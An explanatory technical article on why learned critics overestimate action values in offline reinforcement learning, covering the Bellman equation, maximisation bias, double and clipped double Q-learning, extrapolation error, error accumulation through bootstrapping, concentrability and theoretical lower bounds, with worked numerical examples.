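# Critic overestimation and value-learning error in reinforcement learning from logged data

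## How a critic is trained from logged transitions

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a program that steers a robot or plays a game, uses numerical rewards to learn which actions work best in the long run. Usually the agent learns by trying actions, observing the results and adjusting. In offline reinforcement learning, which older papers call batch reinforcement learning, the agent has only a fixed log of what an earlier controller did and what happened next, and it must learn a better way of behaving from that log.

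Training on logged data is useful where trial and error would be dangerous. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of medical treatment, where records of past prescriptions and outcomes exist but nobody would let a half-trained program experiment on patients.

Many offline methods rely on a critic, a learned function that predicts how much reward will follow an action. The log contains outcomes only for actions the earlier controller took, but a policy that improves on that controller must sometimes act differently. The critic therefore has to estimate the value of actions with little or no data. The standard training procedure then uses those estimates in the critic's training targets, so errors can grow with no data to correct them.

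### Values and the Bellman equation

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. At each time step the environment is in a state s, such as the positions and speeds of a robot's joints. The agent picks an action a, perhaps a set of motor torques, and receives a reward r, a single number. The environment then moves to the next state s′, whose probability depends only on s and a. A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state.

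The return is the sum of all future rewards, discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for every step of delay:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one, and a reward of 1 on every step forever has a discounted sum of 1/(1−γ) = 100.

The Q-function of a policy, Q^π(s,a), is the expected return after taking action a in state s and following π from then on. The critic, written Q(s,a) without the superscript, is a learned approximation to it. The true function satisfies the Bellman equation:

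Q^π(s,a) = E[ r + γQ^π(s′,a′) ]

Here the environment determines the reward r and the next state s′, and the policy chooses the next action a′. The value of an action is the expected immediate reward plus the expected discounted value of taking a′ in s′.

The equation also gives a way to compute Q^π. Start from any guess Q, work out the right-hand side at every state-action pair, take the results as the new guess, and repeat. Call one such round the operator T. To see why the rounds converge, apply T to two different guesses, Q₁ and Q₂, and subtract. The rewards are the same in both, so they cancel:

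|TQ₁(s,a) − TQ₂(s,a)| = γ |E[ Q₁(s′,a′) − Q₂(s′,a′) ]| ≤ γ max |Q₁ − Q₂|

The last step holds because an average cannot exceed the largest value in it. Each round therefore multiplies the largest gap between the two guesses by γ or less, and an operator with this property is called a contraction. If Q₂ is Q^π, which T leaves unchanged, the gap is the other guess's error, so its largest error is multiplied by γ or less each round. At γ = 0.99, any starting guess with a largest error of 100 has a largest error below 1 after about 460 rounds.

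The maximum is taken over every state-action pair, so the argument requires an update at every pair, which a fixed log may not provide. If a pair is never updated, its error remains, and a discounted share of that error passes to the pairs that lead to it. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, make this precise for a critic stored as a table. Trained on a fixed log, the critic converges to the correct values for a different decision process, in which taking an action that was not logged in the current state ends the episode and gives a reward equal to the table's initial value for that pair.

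Finding the best policy, rather than evaluating a given one, requires a target that uses the highest-valued next action, r + γ max Q(s′,a′), with the maximum over a′. This update is also a contraction, and its fixed point is the optimal Q-function. An agent that always picks the highest-valued action under that function behaves optimally.

### One training step

Realistic tasks have far too many states for a table, so the critic is a neural network with parameters θ. The environment's probabilities are unknown as well, which rules out computing the expectation. What the log offers is samples, each a transition (s, a, r, s′). Actor-critic methods train a second network, the actor, to serve as the policy. A typical step runs like this:

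1. Draw a batch of transitions at random from the log.
2. For each transition, run the actor on s′ to get a next action a′.
3. Form the Bellman target y = r + γQ_θ′(s′,a′), where Q_θ′ is the target network, a delayed copy of the critic. If the episode ended at s′, the target is just r.
4. Change θ slightly to reduce the squared gap (Q_θ(s,a) − y)², treating y as a constant.
5. Move the target network a little towards the critic: θ′ ← τθ + (1−τ)θ′, with τ small.
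6. Change the actor slightly so that the actions it proposes at logged states get higher values from the critic. The logged actions play no part in this update.

Step 3 is bootstrapping, in which the critic learns from a target that contains another of its own estimates. This lets the agent learn a route that no single logged trip contains. Suppose the log holds one trip from A to B and another from B to C, but none from A to C. Bootstrapping carries the value of reaching C back through B to A, so the agent can learn to go from A to C. Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020) call this stitching in *D4RL*, a paper that introduced a set of test tasks.

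Without the target network, the label in step 4 would move with every update. A neural network tends to generalise between neighbouring states, so raising Q(s,a) tends to raise Q(s′,a′), and with it the label that Q(s,a) is being fitted to. With τ = 0.005, the target network, a delayed copy of the critic, closes half of any gap to a stationary critic in about 140 steps. Other implementations copy the whole critic to the target network at intervals, such as every 1,000 iterations.

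Some numbers make the step concrete. Take a discount of 0.99 and a single logged transition with reward 1.

| Quantity | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| s, a, s′ | as recorded | the log |
| r | 1 | the log |
| a′ | the actor's choice at s′ | the model |
| Q_θ′(s′,a′) | 60 | the model (target network) |
| Q_θ(s,a) | 50 | the model (critic) |
| Target y | 1 + 0.99 × 60 = 60.4 | 1 from the log, 59.4 from the model |

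If the update closes a tenth of the gap, the estimate for the logged action rises from 50 to 51.04. (A table would change only that entry. A network shares its parameters across all inputs, so other estimates shift as well.)

Suppose the log also records the earlier controller's action at s′, and the target network values that action at 52. Using the logged action in the target would give y = 1 + 0.99 × 52 = 52.48. The other 7.92 in the original target comes entirely from the network's estimate that the actor's choice is 8 points better than the logged one, and this transition contains no evidence for that estimate. Because the actor is trained to choose actions the critic values highly, errors in such estimates tend to be overestimates.

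Other algorithms use variations of the same procedure. Q-learning has no actor and takes the maximum over a′ directly, which is easy with a few discrete actions but impractical with continuous ones like torques. Fitted Q-iteration holds the target fixed and runs the regression to convergence before computing new targets. The original Q-learning takes one small step per transition. DQN, the deep-learning version of Q-learning, is between these two and takes many small steps on stored data. Levine and colleagues write all of these as one loop with an adjustable number of transitions to collect and gradient steps to take per round. Setting the number of transitions to zero and starting with a full store of data turns any of them into an offline algorithm, at least in principle.

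Bellman residual minimisation drops the "treat y as a constant" rule in step 4 and lets the gradient change both Q(s,a) and Q(s′,a′). *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) compares it with fitted Q-evaluation, which keeps the target fixed and estimates the value of one given policy. The two methods use the same squared loss and differ only in whether the gradient also changes Q(s′,a′).

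### Three different errors

Discussions of critic training refer to at least three quantities as "the error", and it is easy to slide from one to another.

The temporal difference (TD) error for a single sampled transition is Q(s,a) − (r + γQ(s′,a′)). In the example it is 50 − 60.4 = −10.4. Many textbooks subtract in the opposite order, which flips the sign but leaves the squared loss unchanged.

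The Bellman residual is the average TD error at a state-action pair over all the rewards, next states and next actions that could follow. If both the environment and the policy are deterministic, the two are equal because only one outcome is possible. Otherwise they can differ a lot. For example, if an action ends the episode and gives a reward of 0 or 2 with equal probability, a perfect critic values it at 1. Each TD error is then +1 or −1, but the residual is zero. A log that contains the action only once provides just one of these TD errors, so the residual often can't be determined from logged data.

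The value error, Q(s,a) − Q^π(s,a), is the critic's estimate minus the true value. This is the error that matters for choosing actions, but it usually cannot be determined from a log alone, since the true value depends on what would happen if the policy ran. Suppose the true value of the logged action in the example is 40, so that the value error before the update is +10. The update moves the estimate towards its target, which shrinks the TD error from −10.4 to −9.36, as intended, but increases the value error to +11.04.

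Fujimoto and colleagues state in the 2022 paper that the residual is zero at every state-action pair if and only if the value error is zero at every pair. Like the contraction argument, this equivalence requires considering every pair. A log covers only some of them, and a small residual on those pairs guarantees much less about the value error.

### Which actions and states the log covers

The policy that produced the log is called the behaviour policy. It may combine several policies, such as those of different human operators or successive versions of a program. An action is unsupported in a given state if the behaviour policy rarely or never takes it there. An action is out-of-sample if it does not appear in the dataset at that state, even if the behaviour policy could well have taken it.

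An action can be supported, meaning the behaviour policy could choose it, and still be out-of-sample, meaning it never appears in the log at that state. If a state appears 20 times in the log and the behaviour policy picks some action there 5% of the time, there is a 36% chance that the action is never logged. With continuous actions, almost every action is out-of-sample because two draws almost never match exactly, but many are close enough to logged actions for a network to interpolate. Unsupported actions are harder because there may be no logged actions nearby. Papers often call unsupported actions out-of-distribution (OOD), though some use the term loosely for both unsupported and out-of-sample actions.

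States are a different matter. During training the critic meets new actions and no new states, as Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) point out in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*: s′ comes from the log, and only a′ comes from the policy. (A small exception is the last state of a recording that someone cut short. It appears as s′ and never as s, so the critic gets no direct training there.)

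New states become a problem once the finished policy runs. A slightly different action leads to a slightly unfamiliar state, where the next action is more likely to be wrong. Levine and colleagues illustrate this with a 2011 result by Ross and colleagues on a much easier problem, in which the log gives the correct action for every state and the policy only has to imitate it. If the policy errs at a rate ε on logged states and episodes last H steps, the best possible bound on the number of mistakes grows with H²ε. If the learner can also visit the states its own policy reaches and get correct actions there, the bound improves to Hε. For 100-step episodes and an error rate of one in a thousand, the bounds are 10 mistakes and 0.1 mistakes, up to a constant factor.

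### Fixed datasets and growing buffers

In most deep reinforcement learning called "off-policy", the agent stores its past transitions in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it. The agent also keeps acting and adding to the buffer, which allows a correction that is missing when the dataset is fixed. If the critic overrates an action, the policy tries it, the worse-than-predicted result enters the buffer, and later updates lower the estimate.

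Fujimoto and colleagues isolated this effect in their 2019 paper. They trained two agents side by side for a million steps on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Both used DDPG, an actor-critic algorithm much like the one above, and both learned from the same buffer, but only one agent acted and added data to it. The passive agent did much worse in every trial, and its value estimates were unstable while the active agent's stayed steady. The buffer was growing for both agents, so adding new data was evidently not enough, and that data has to come from the learner's own choices or something close to them.

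Plain off-policy methods can still be useful on a fixed log. Levine and colleagues cite QT-Opt, a 2018 robot system that used a form of Q-learning to learn to grasp objects from about 500,000 logged attempts. Further practice on real robots improved it considerably. They also note that a behaviour policy that picks actions uniformly at random gives every action support, and that standard actor-critic training can do very well on such data.

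Much of the evidence on offline methods comes from D4RL, a benchmark that Fu and colleagues released in 2020. It pairs fixed datasets, typically of a million steps, with simulators for testing the trained policy. Its normalised score is 100 × (policy's return − random policy's return) / (expert's return − random policy's return), so a score of 0 matches random actions and 100 matches an expert. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists reference returns of −280.18 (random) and 12,135 (expert) for the HalfCheetah running task, so a return of 6,000 scores about 51.

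## Why the training target overstates the value of actions missing from the data

The learned policy favours actions with high estimates, so Bellman targets are too high on average, even if the critic's errors are negative as often as they are positive. These errors are usually larger for actions missing from the log, so the overestimation is larger for those actions too.

### The maximum of noisy estimates

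Suppose the critic's estimate for each action at s′ is the true value plus a random error that averages zero. The largest estimate is at least as large as the estimate for any particular action, so its average is at least as large as that action's average. This applies to the best action too, which gives

E[ max Q(s′,a) ] ≥ max E[ Q(s′,a) ]

with both maxima taken over a. (This is a case of Jensen's inequality, which holds for any convex function.) The right-hand side is the true value of the best action. The left-hand side is what Q-learning puts into its target on average. Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, identified this gap, now known as maximisation bias, as a prime reason why Q-learning often failed when combined with neural networks and similar approximators. It is related to the winner's curse in auctions, where the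 highest bidder tends to be someone who overestimated the prize.

They also calculated its size in a simple case. Take n equally good actions whose errors are independent and uniform between −ε and ε. Rescale each error to run from 0 to 1. The largest of n such numbers is below x with probability xⁿ, so its average is n/(n+1). Converting back to the original scale:

E[largest error] = 2ε × n/(n+1) − ε = ε(n−1)/(n+1)

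With a single action, the bias is zero because there is nothing to choose between. With two actions, it is ε/3. With ten actions and ε = 1, it is 9/11, or about 0.82, and a discount of 0.99 reduces the amount added to the target to 0.81. If this happens in every state, each target also includes the discounted bias of the next state, so the total bias b satisfies b = 0.81 + 0.99b, which gives b = 81. If rewards are at most 1 per step, no true value can exceed 100.

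The bias is largest when all actions are equally good. If the best action is better than the rest by more than 2ε, errors of at most ε can't change which action has the highest estimate, and the bias disappears. Thrun and Schwartz expected a large bias in navigation, where many small movements lead to about equally good places, and a small one in games with few good moves. Choosing continuous motor torques is more like navigation. In Thrun and Schwartz's simulated robot task, where no true value could exceed 1, one of the weaker approximators often produced values too high by 10 or more.

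The noise can also come from the rewards, even without function approximation. *Double Q-learning* (Van Hasselt, 2010) tested tabular Q-learning on roulette, where the actions were 170 bets that lose about 5 cents per dollar on average and leaving the table, which pays $0. After 100,000 rounds of updates to every action with a standard learning rate, Q-learning's estimated value for every bet was more than $22.

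Overestimation doesn't require the errors to be independent, or even random. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) considered m equally good actions whose errors sum to zero and have a mean square of C. They proved that the largest error is at least √(C/(m−1)). With ten actions and C = 1/3, the mean square of a uniform error between −1 and 1, the overestimate is at least 0.19.

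The same paper illustrates a problem close to the offline one. The researchers gave ten actions the same true value in each state, then fitted a separate polynomial for each action, using exact true values at a handful of states. Each action's sample left out two neighbouring states. The highest of the ten curves was above the true value almost everywhere. More flexible polynomials passed through every sample point but had larger errors between them, which made the overestimation worse. So a critic can fit all its data exactly and still overestimate where data are missing.

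Overestimation isn't always harmful. If every value is too high by the same amount, the ranking of actions doesn't change. DQN played Pong optimally despite slightly overestimating its values. But van Hasselt and colleagues found overestimation in all 49 Atari games they tested, and in two of them, Asterix and Wizard of Wor, scores fell as the estimates rose sharply.

### Using a second critic

Q-learning uses the same estimates to choose the next action and to evaluate it, so an error that gets an action chosen also inflates the target. Van Hasselt's remedy, double Q-learning, keeps two critics, A and B, and uses each transition to update only one of them, picked at random. When A is updated, A chooses the next action and B evaluates it:

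y = r + γQ_B(s′, a*), where a* is the action with the highest Q_A(s′,a)

If B's errors are independent of A's, B doesn't tend to overrate the action A picked. The bias falls to zero in the example with ten equally good actions, but becomes negative when the actions differ. For example, if two actions have true values of 1 and 0 and A picks the worse one 20% of the time, B's evaluation averages 0.8, which is 0.2 below the value of the best action.

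Double DQN, the 2015 deep-learning version, avoids training a second critic by having the current network choose the action and the target network evaluate it. This raised the median score on 49 Atari games from 93.5% to 114.7% of the human reference score. But the target network is a delayed copy of the current one, so their errors are correlated. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, found that overestimation persists for this reason. They trained two Q-functions on separate batches, with each evaluating the other's choices. This reduced overestimation further and beat Double DQN on 47 of 57 Atari games. Their agents kept collecting new data during training, so these results aren't evidence about learning from fixed logs.

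An actor can cause the same bias without taking an explicit maximum. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) compares two small updates to the same actor, one following the critic's gradient and the other following the gradient of the true values. The critic rates the first updated actor at least as highly as the second, but the first actor's true value is no higher. If the critic doesn't underestimate the second actor on average, its estimate for the first must be too high or, at best, exactly right. The paper also reports clear overestimation in DDPG on two simulated walking robots.

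Double DQN's method did little to reduce overestimation in actor-critic training, because the actor changes so slowly that the current and target networks stay almost identical. Using two separate actor-critic pairs worked better, but some overestimation remained. The critics shared a replay buffer and were used to compute each other's targets, so their errors weren't independent.

The researchers therefore proposed clipped double Q-learning, which takes the smaller of two critics' estimates:

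y = r + γ min(Q₁(s′,a′), Q₂(s′,a′))

This target can never be higher than the first critic's alone. It can easily be too low. If the two critics' errors for a fixed action are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, the lower of the two averages −1/3. Fujimoto and colleagues accepted this because the actor avoids actions with low estimates, so underestimates are less likely to spread through later targets. Taking the minimum also favours actions for which the critics' estimates are similar. However, *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (2021) showed that, in Thrun and Schwartz's noise model, both double and clipped double Q-learning can have several approximate fixed points, so training could settle near the wrong values.

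These methods reduce the part of the error that differs between the critics. Two critics trained on the same log, usually with the same architecture, are likely to extrapolate to a missing action in similar ways. If both overrate it by about 8 points and their separate errors are about 1 point, taking the minimum or swapping roles changes the target by about 1 point and leaves most of the 8-point error. Neither method adds a transition showing what the missing action does. In a test on expert data, an ensemble of ten critics steadied value estimates but was not enough to keep a policy to the expert's actions.

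### Extrapolation error and its three causes

In a 2019 paper on learning from fixed logs, Fujimoto and colleagues call the value error at actions missing from the data "extrapolation error" and attribute it to three related causes.

The first source of error is absent data. The target depends on an estimate of Q(s′,a′), which can be arbitrarily wrong if the log has nothing near that pair. In a table, the entry for a missing action keeps its initial value, which may well be too low. A neural network computes a value from parameters fitted to other actions and states, so that value changes whenever those parameters do.

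The second cause is that the log is a biased sample of the environment's dynamics, which affects logged actions too. The Bellman equation averages over every state that could follow an action, but the critic can average only over the next states recorded in the log. Suppose an action makes a robot fall 10% of the time and appears in the log three times. There is a 73% chance that none of the three records shows a fall, in which case the critic values the action as if it never caused one.

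The third problem is that the critic's average loss weights state-action pairs by how often they appear in the log, rather than how often the learned policy chooses them. If the learned policy mostly takes actions that make up 0.1% of the log, errors on those actions add little to the loss, so training does little to correct them. Reweighting the loss towards the learned policy's choices helps only if the log contains those choices.

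The positive bias arises because the policy selects actions with high estimates, not because any of these causes favours overestimates in itself. Larger errors produce larger overestimates for the policy to select. Beeson, Ireland and Montana (2024), in *An Investigation of Offline Reinforcement Learning in Factorisable Action Spaces*, make this explicit by splitting Thrun and Schwartz's noise in two, with small errors for actions in the data and larger ones for missing actions. They then take the maximum over both groups together.

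To see the effect, take ten equally good actions again, with errors of up to 0.1 for logged actions and up to 1 for missing ones:

| Logged actions | Missing actions | Average overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.78 |

The overestimation bias more than triples when a single action is missing from the data. In Beeson and colleagues' maze experiments, a form of Q-learning with no offline correction did no better than random behaviour, whatever the quality of the logged data.

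### The error equation for a table

For a critic stored as a table, Fujimoto and colleagues derived an exact equation for the error. Let p(s′|s,a) be the true probability of reaching s′, and let p_B(s′|s,a) be the fraction of times that s′ followed this state and action in the log. Q_B is the value function that the log implies for the policy π. The paper subtracts the estimate from the true value. With the order reversed, so that a positive e is an overestimate, the equation is:

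e(s,a) = Σ [p_B(s′|s,a) − p(s′|s,a)] × [r + γ Σ π(a′|s′) Q_B(s′,a′)] + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) Σ π(a′|s′) e(s′,a′)

The outer sums run over next states s′ and the inner sums over next actions a′. The first bracket is the error in the logged data's probability for each next state. The second is the estimated value of reaching that state, including the immediate reward, so an error in the probability matters more when the state's estimated value is high. The last term is the discounted average of the error already present at the next state, taken over the environment's true transitions and the policy's actions there.

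In the falling robot example, suppose the second bracket is 60 if the robot stays upright and 0 if it falls, which ends the episode. The log contains no falls, so the first term is (1 − 0.9) × 60 + (0 − 0.1) × 0 = 6. If the critic also overestimates the value of the policy's next action by 10 when the robot stays upright, the last term adds 0.99 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.91. The total error is 14.91, so the critic gives the action a value of 60 when its true value is 45.09.

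If a pair never appears in the log, there are no fractions to compute, so the paper uses the earlier convention for unlogged actions.

It also follows from the equation that a policy's evaluation is exact for all possible rewards if and only if the logged fractions match the true probabilities at every state-action pair the policy visits. In a deterministic environment, one logged transition per pair is enough, so a tabular critic can exactly evaluate any policy that stays within the logged pairs. When outcomes are random, an exact match may require infinite data.

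### Three logs from a simulated robot

To see how extrapolation error affects a neural network, Fujimoto and colleagues trained DDPG on three kinds of data from Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot. One was the concurrent experiment described earlier, which compared an acting agent and a passive one side by side. In the other two, a new, randomly initialized agent learned from a completed log of a million transitions. They checked the critic's estimates by running the current policy in the simulator from logged state-action pairs to the end of the episode.

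| Data | How the researchers made it | Performance of the agent that could not act | Its value estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final buffer | Trained an agent for a million steps with heavy random noise on its actions, and kept every transition | Much worse than the agent that collected the data | Highly unstable |
| Concurrent | Trained an acting agent with milder noise, and let a passive agent learn from the same growing buffer | Much worse than the acting agent in every trial | Unstable |
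| Imitation | Used a fully trained agent as an expert to record a million transitions | Failed to learn | Diverged rapidly |

The noise in the final-buffer experiment was meant to produce a wide range of states and actions, but it still wasn't enough for the agent to learn well from the log. The failure in the imitation experiment is more surprising, because the log was full of good behaviour that an agent could have copied to do well. Plain imitation of the logged actions did best of all the methods tested on that task.

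Expert data seldom shows the results of bad actions. An expert takes much the same action each time it reaches a given state, and high returns follow. Little in those examples trains a network to give low values to other actions. If its estimates rise in some direction away from the expert's action, the actor moves that way, and the log contains no poor outcomes there to correct the estimates. In the Hopper experiment, the agent quickly began to choose actions the expert would not have taken.

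A small example in the same paper shows how a log of only optimal actions can mislead a learner. There are two states, s₀ and s₁, and two actions, a₀ and a₁. Taking a₁ in s₀ earns 1, and everything else earns 0. The best policy alternates between a₁ in s₀ and a₀ in s₁, and the log contains only those two transitions. The learner is kernel-based, meaning it estimates an action's value in one state by averaging over the states where that action was logged. Each action was logged in only one state, so the learner gives it the same value in both. At γ = 0.99, these values are 50.25 for a₁ and 49.75 for a₀. Each value is correct in the state where its action was logged, but the learner prefers a₁ in both states, which is wrong in s₁.

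Random data can be more useful than expert data. DDPG learned two very small tasks, swinging up a pendulum and reaching with a two-jointed arm, from only 5,000 steps of random behaviour. These tasks are much easier than Hopper, so this isn't a fair comparison of random and expert data, but it suggests that coverage matters more than the quality of the logged behaviour when the critic is uncorrected. On harder tasks, random behaviour usually fails for a different reason: it never reaches most of the states that matter.

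### Why acting corrects an overestimate

In the worked training step earlier, the target network gave the actor's choice at s′ a value of 60. Suppose its true value is 45. An agent that can interact with the environment will tend to try that action. If the targets from the resulting transitions average 45 and each update closes a tenth of the gap, 20 updates reduce the overestimate from 15 to about 1.8. The overestimate may also help by making the agent explore.

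A fixed log has no transition that takes that action at s′, so no target pulls its estimate towards 45. The estimate can still change because the network shares parameters across actions, and it may well move away from 45. In the example, the inflated target raised the estimate for the logged action from 50 to 51.04. That update can also raise the estimate for the missing action, which raises the next target.

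Training targets spread errors in the values of missing actions to the estimates for well-covered actions, which then push the extrapolated values higher still. Fakoor, Mueller and colleagues (2021) call the result "extrapolation-inflated overestimation" in *Continuous Doubly Constrained Batch Reinforcement Learning*. Gulcehre, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2021) describe the same loop in *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* and add that small datasets make it worse, because more actions are missing and networks extrapolate less reliably.

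An agent that collects new data can still overestimate action values, as DQN did in all 49 Atari games. Trying an overrated action corrects that error, but the maximum then falls on whichever action is now most overrated. Collecting new data therefore tends to limit how far individual errors grow, but it doesn't remove maximisation bias.

Some overestimates need no correction. Fakoor and colleagues point out that an inflated value has no effect on behaviour if it stays well below the value of a logged action in the same state, or if the policy never finds the inflated action. They also treat a shift in all of a state's values as less important, because it doesn't change which action is chosen there. An upward shift can still do harm through bootstrapping, because it makes actions that lead to that state look better than they are.

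In 1993, Thrun and Schwartz suggested a remedy that requires no new data. They proposed biasing function approximators towards low predictions where data are sparse, for instance by adding made-up training points with low target values. They expected this to reduce overestimation by making underestimation more likely.

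## How errors build up through repeated bootstrapping, and what shorter chains change

*Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (Kumar, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) shows how much error can build up as bootstrapping passes it back from one state-action pair to the pairs before it. The amount depends on how many backups (target computations) lie between a reward and an early state, so several newer methods use fewer, longer backups.

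### How a small residual becomes a large error

In round k of fitted Q-iteration, regression fits a new critic Q_k to targets from the previous critic, Q_(k−1). Write those targets as TQ_(k−1), where T now uses the highest-valued next action. The fit is imperfect, and δ_k(s,a) = |Q_k(s,a) − TQ_(k−1)(s,a)| is the size of the Bellman residual that remains. The total error ζ_k(s,a) is the distance between Q_k(s,a) and the optimal value Q*(s,a). Since T leaves Q* unchanged, the error splits into two parts:

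Q_k − Q* = (Q_k − TQ_(k−1)) + (TQ_(k−1) − TQ*)

The first part has size δ_k. By the contraction argument, the second is at most the discounted error at the next state, so

ζ_k(s,a) ≤ δ_k(s,a) + γ E[ max ζ_(k−1)(s′,a′) ]

with the maximum over a′. (The paper writes the maximum outside the average, which makes no difference if the next state is certain.)

Suppose γ = 0.99, the residual is at most 0.1 everywhere, and the first critic is exact. The error can reach 0.1 after one round, 0.1 + 0.099 after two, and can keep growing towards a limit of 0.1/(1−γ), which is 10. It can reach half that limit in 69 rounds. At γ = 0.999 the limit is 100.

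This worst case requires residuals with the same sign. For example, with a discount factor of 0.99, a single state that leads back to itself and gives a reward of 1 per step has a true value of 100. If every fit is 0.1 above its target, the critic's estimate settles at 110. If the fits alternate between 0.1 above and 0.1 below, the error never exceeds about 0.1. Real residuals are somewhere in between, but taking the maximum over next actions favours positive errors, which makes cancellation less likely.

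Assuming a residual of 0.1 everywhere is also optimistic for offline learning. Training never directly reduces the residual at actions missing from the log, so it could be 50 at one of them. If the maximum falls on that action, discounting only reduces the error to about 45 ten steps earlier and about 18 a hundred steps earlier.

### More expert data did not help

Ordinary regression errors tend to shrink as the dataset grows. To test whether the critic's error does too, Kumar and colleagues trained soft actor-critic (SAC), an actor-critic algorithm with a randomised policy, on varying numbers of expert transitions from the HalfCheetah running task. The policies earned negative returns while the critic's estimates were large and positive, and extra data did not close the gap.

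*Data-driven deep reinforcement learning* (Kumar, 2020) reports that performance got worse as training continued on a log of 100,000 transitions. This looks like overfitting, but increasing the log from 10,000 transitions to 100,000 should have reduced overfitting, and it didn't fix the problem. The values diverged in some runs and settled at the wrong level in others. The final policies could be much worse than the average behaviour in the log.

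The extra expert data hardly changed the log's coverage. But Kumar and colleagues found that an actor-critic method with no offline correction often did well when trained on a million transitions of uniformly random behaviour. We would expect this if missing actions were the main source of error.

### Concentrability and the choice of policies

One remedy is to restrict which policies can choose the next action in the target. How much a restriction hurts depends on how well the log covers the states that the allowed policies would reach. The concentrability coefficient measures this coverage.

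Let Π be the set of allowed policies and μ(s) the share of the log at state s. For each number of steps k, let c(k) be the smallest number such that k steps under policies from Π never reach any state with a probability above c(k)μ(s). The policies can change from step to step. The coefficient is a weighted average:

C(Π) = (1−γ)² Σ kγ^(k−1) c(k)

The sum runs over k from 1 upwards, and the weights add up to 1. At γ = 0.99 the weighted average of k is 199 steps, so mismatches far from the start matter a lot. C(Π) is 1 if the log matches the state frequencies of every allowed policy at every step. If some allowed policy can reach a state 30 times as often as that state appears in the log, the corresponding c(k) is at least 30. If an allowed policy can reach a state that the log doesn't contain, C(Π) is infinite.

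Kumar and colleagues use it to bound the expected loss of return, compared with the optimal policy, after many rounds of training:

loss ≤ γ/(1−γ)² × C(Π) × E_μ[ max E_π[δ(s,a)] ] + α(Π)/(1−γ)

The expression E_μ[ max E_π[δ(s,a)] ] finds the largest average residual for any allowed policy π in each logged state, then averages these values over the log. This includes actions missing from the log if policies in Π can choose them. C(Π) accounts for states that occur more often under these policies than in the log.

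The factor γ/(1−γ)² is 9,900 at γ = 0.99. One power of 1/(1−γ) comes from errors accumulating in the critic, as in the recursion. The other appears because a policy that relies on wrong values can lose a little reward at every step.

The last term accounts for the loss from restricting the policies. α(Π) is the most that a single backup of the optimal values can lose when the next action must come from an allowed policy. It is zero if Π contains an optimal policy.

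With a residual of 0.1 and perfect coverage, the first term alone is 990. (The paper's proof also has a factor of 2 on this term that the stated theorem leaves out.) If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than 100, so the bound is useless as a prediction. It is more useful for showing a trade-off. Allowing more policies can raise C(Π) and the residual under the worst of them, while allowing fewer can exclude the good ones and raise α(Π).

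As a compromise, Kumar and colleagues suggest excluding only actions that the behaviour policy takes with probability below some threshold ε. They prove that C(Π) then has a finite bound, though the bound is large if the allowed policies can reach states that are very rare in the log. Their BEAR algorithm uses an approximate version of this rule.

In a small gridworld example, the task is to get from the top-left corner to the bottom-left, but the behaviour policy heads for the bottom-right, with occasional random moves. With no restriction on next actions, large errors spread from rarely visited regions into well-covered ones. Evaluating only the behaviour policy reduces this spread, but it gives the values of a policy that goes to the wrong corner. An intermediate restriction keeps most of the error in the rarely visited regions and still allows a good route.

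### Good coverage is not always enough

The 2019 bound applies to one family of algorithms. Two theoretical papers show more generally that a better algorithm could not learn from weaker data. Both assume realizability, which means that the critic can represent the true value function. In ordinary regression, realizability and a well-spread dataset are enough to learn from a reasonable number of samples.

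In *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) assume that every policy's value function is an exact linear combination of d known features and that the log covers all directions in feature space as evenly as possible. Even so, they construct an environment in which any algorithm needs on the order of (d/2)^H samples to estimate a policy's value to within a constant error, where H is the number of steps in an episode.

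The environment has H levels, one for each step. Each level has m = d/2 ordinary states, which the log covers evenly, and one special state, which the log never contains. The special state's features are the sum of m ordinary feature vectors divided by √m. If the matching ordinary values are all v, linearity gives the special state a value of √m × v. One of the two actions in each ordinary state leads to the next level's special state, so that value passes up a level and is multiplied by √m again.

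The amplification is a true property of the environment, so the linear model does not cause it. The only informative rewards in the log are on the last level, where each is +1 or −1 and the average is either 0 or m^(−H/2). Which average is the true one determines whether the policy is worth 0 or 1 at the start. With 20 features and 10 steps, the learner must distinguish an average reward of 0 from one of 0.00001, which takes on the order of 10 billion samples.

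Here the log covers the features but not the special states, so the concentrability coefficient is infinite. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation*, ask whether a finite coefficient would solve the problem. They use a strict version of this condition, which requires that at every time step and under every policy, the probability of each state-action pair is at most C times its share of the log.

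They prove that this isn't enough either. In their first construction, C is at most 16, there are two actions, and the learner chooses between only two candidate value functions, one of which is correct for every policy. Any algorithm still needs a number of samples that grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of states. For an environment with 10¹⁸ states, that is a million samples, up to a constant factor.

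The difficulty comes from over-coverage, meaning that the log includes states that no policy can reach. These states create misleading correlations with the states that matter. A second theorem covers logs from a mixture of policies, which, like real logs, contain only states that some controller visited. The required number of samples then grows either with the number of states, or exponentially with C or with 1/(1−γ).

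These are worst cases, and a real robot's task may not resemble them. Wang and colleagues give two conditions under which learning is feasible. One is low distribution shift, with a limit on the product of the error amplification factors over all steps. A factor of 1.01 per step compounds to only 2.7 over 100 steps, but a factor of 1.1 compounds to about 13,800. The other is completeness, which means that a Bellman update of any function the critic can represent gives another function it can represent. Completeness is a much stronger condition than realizability, and adding a single function to the critic's class can break it.

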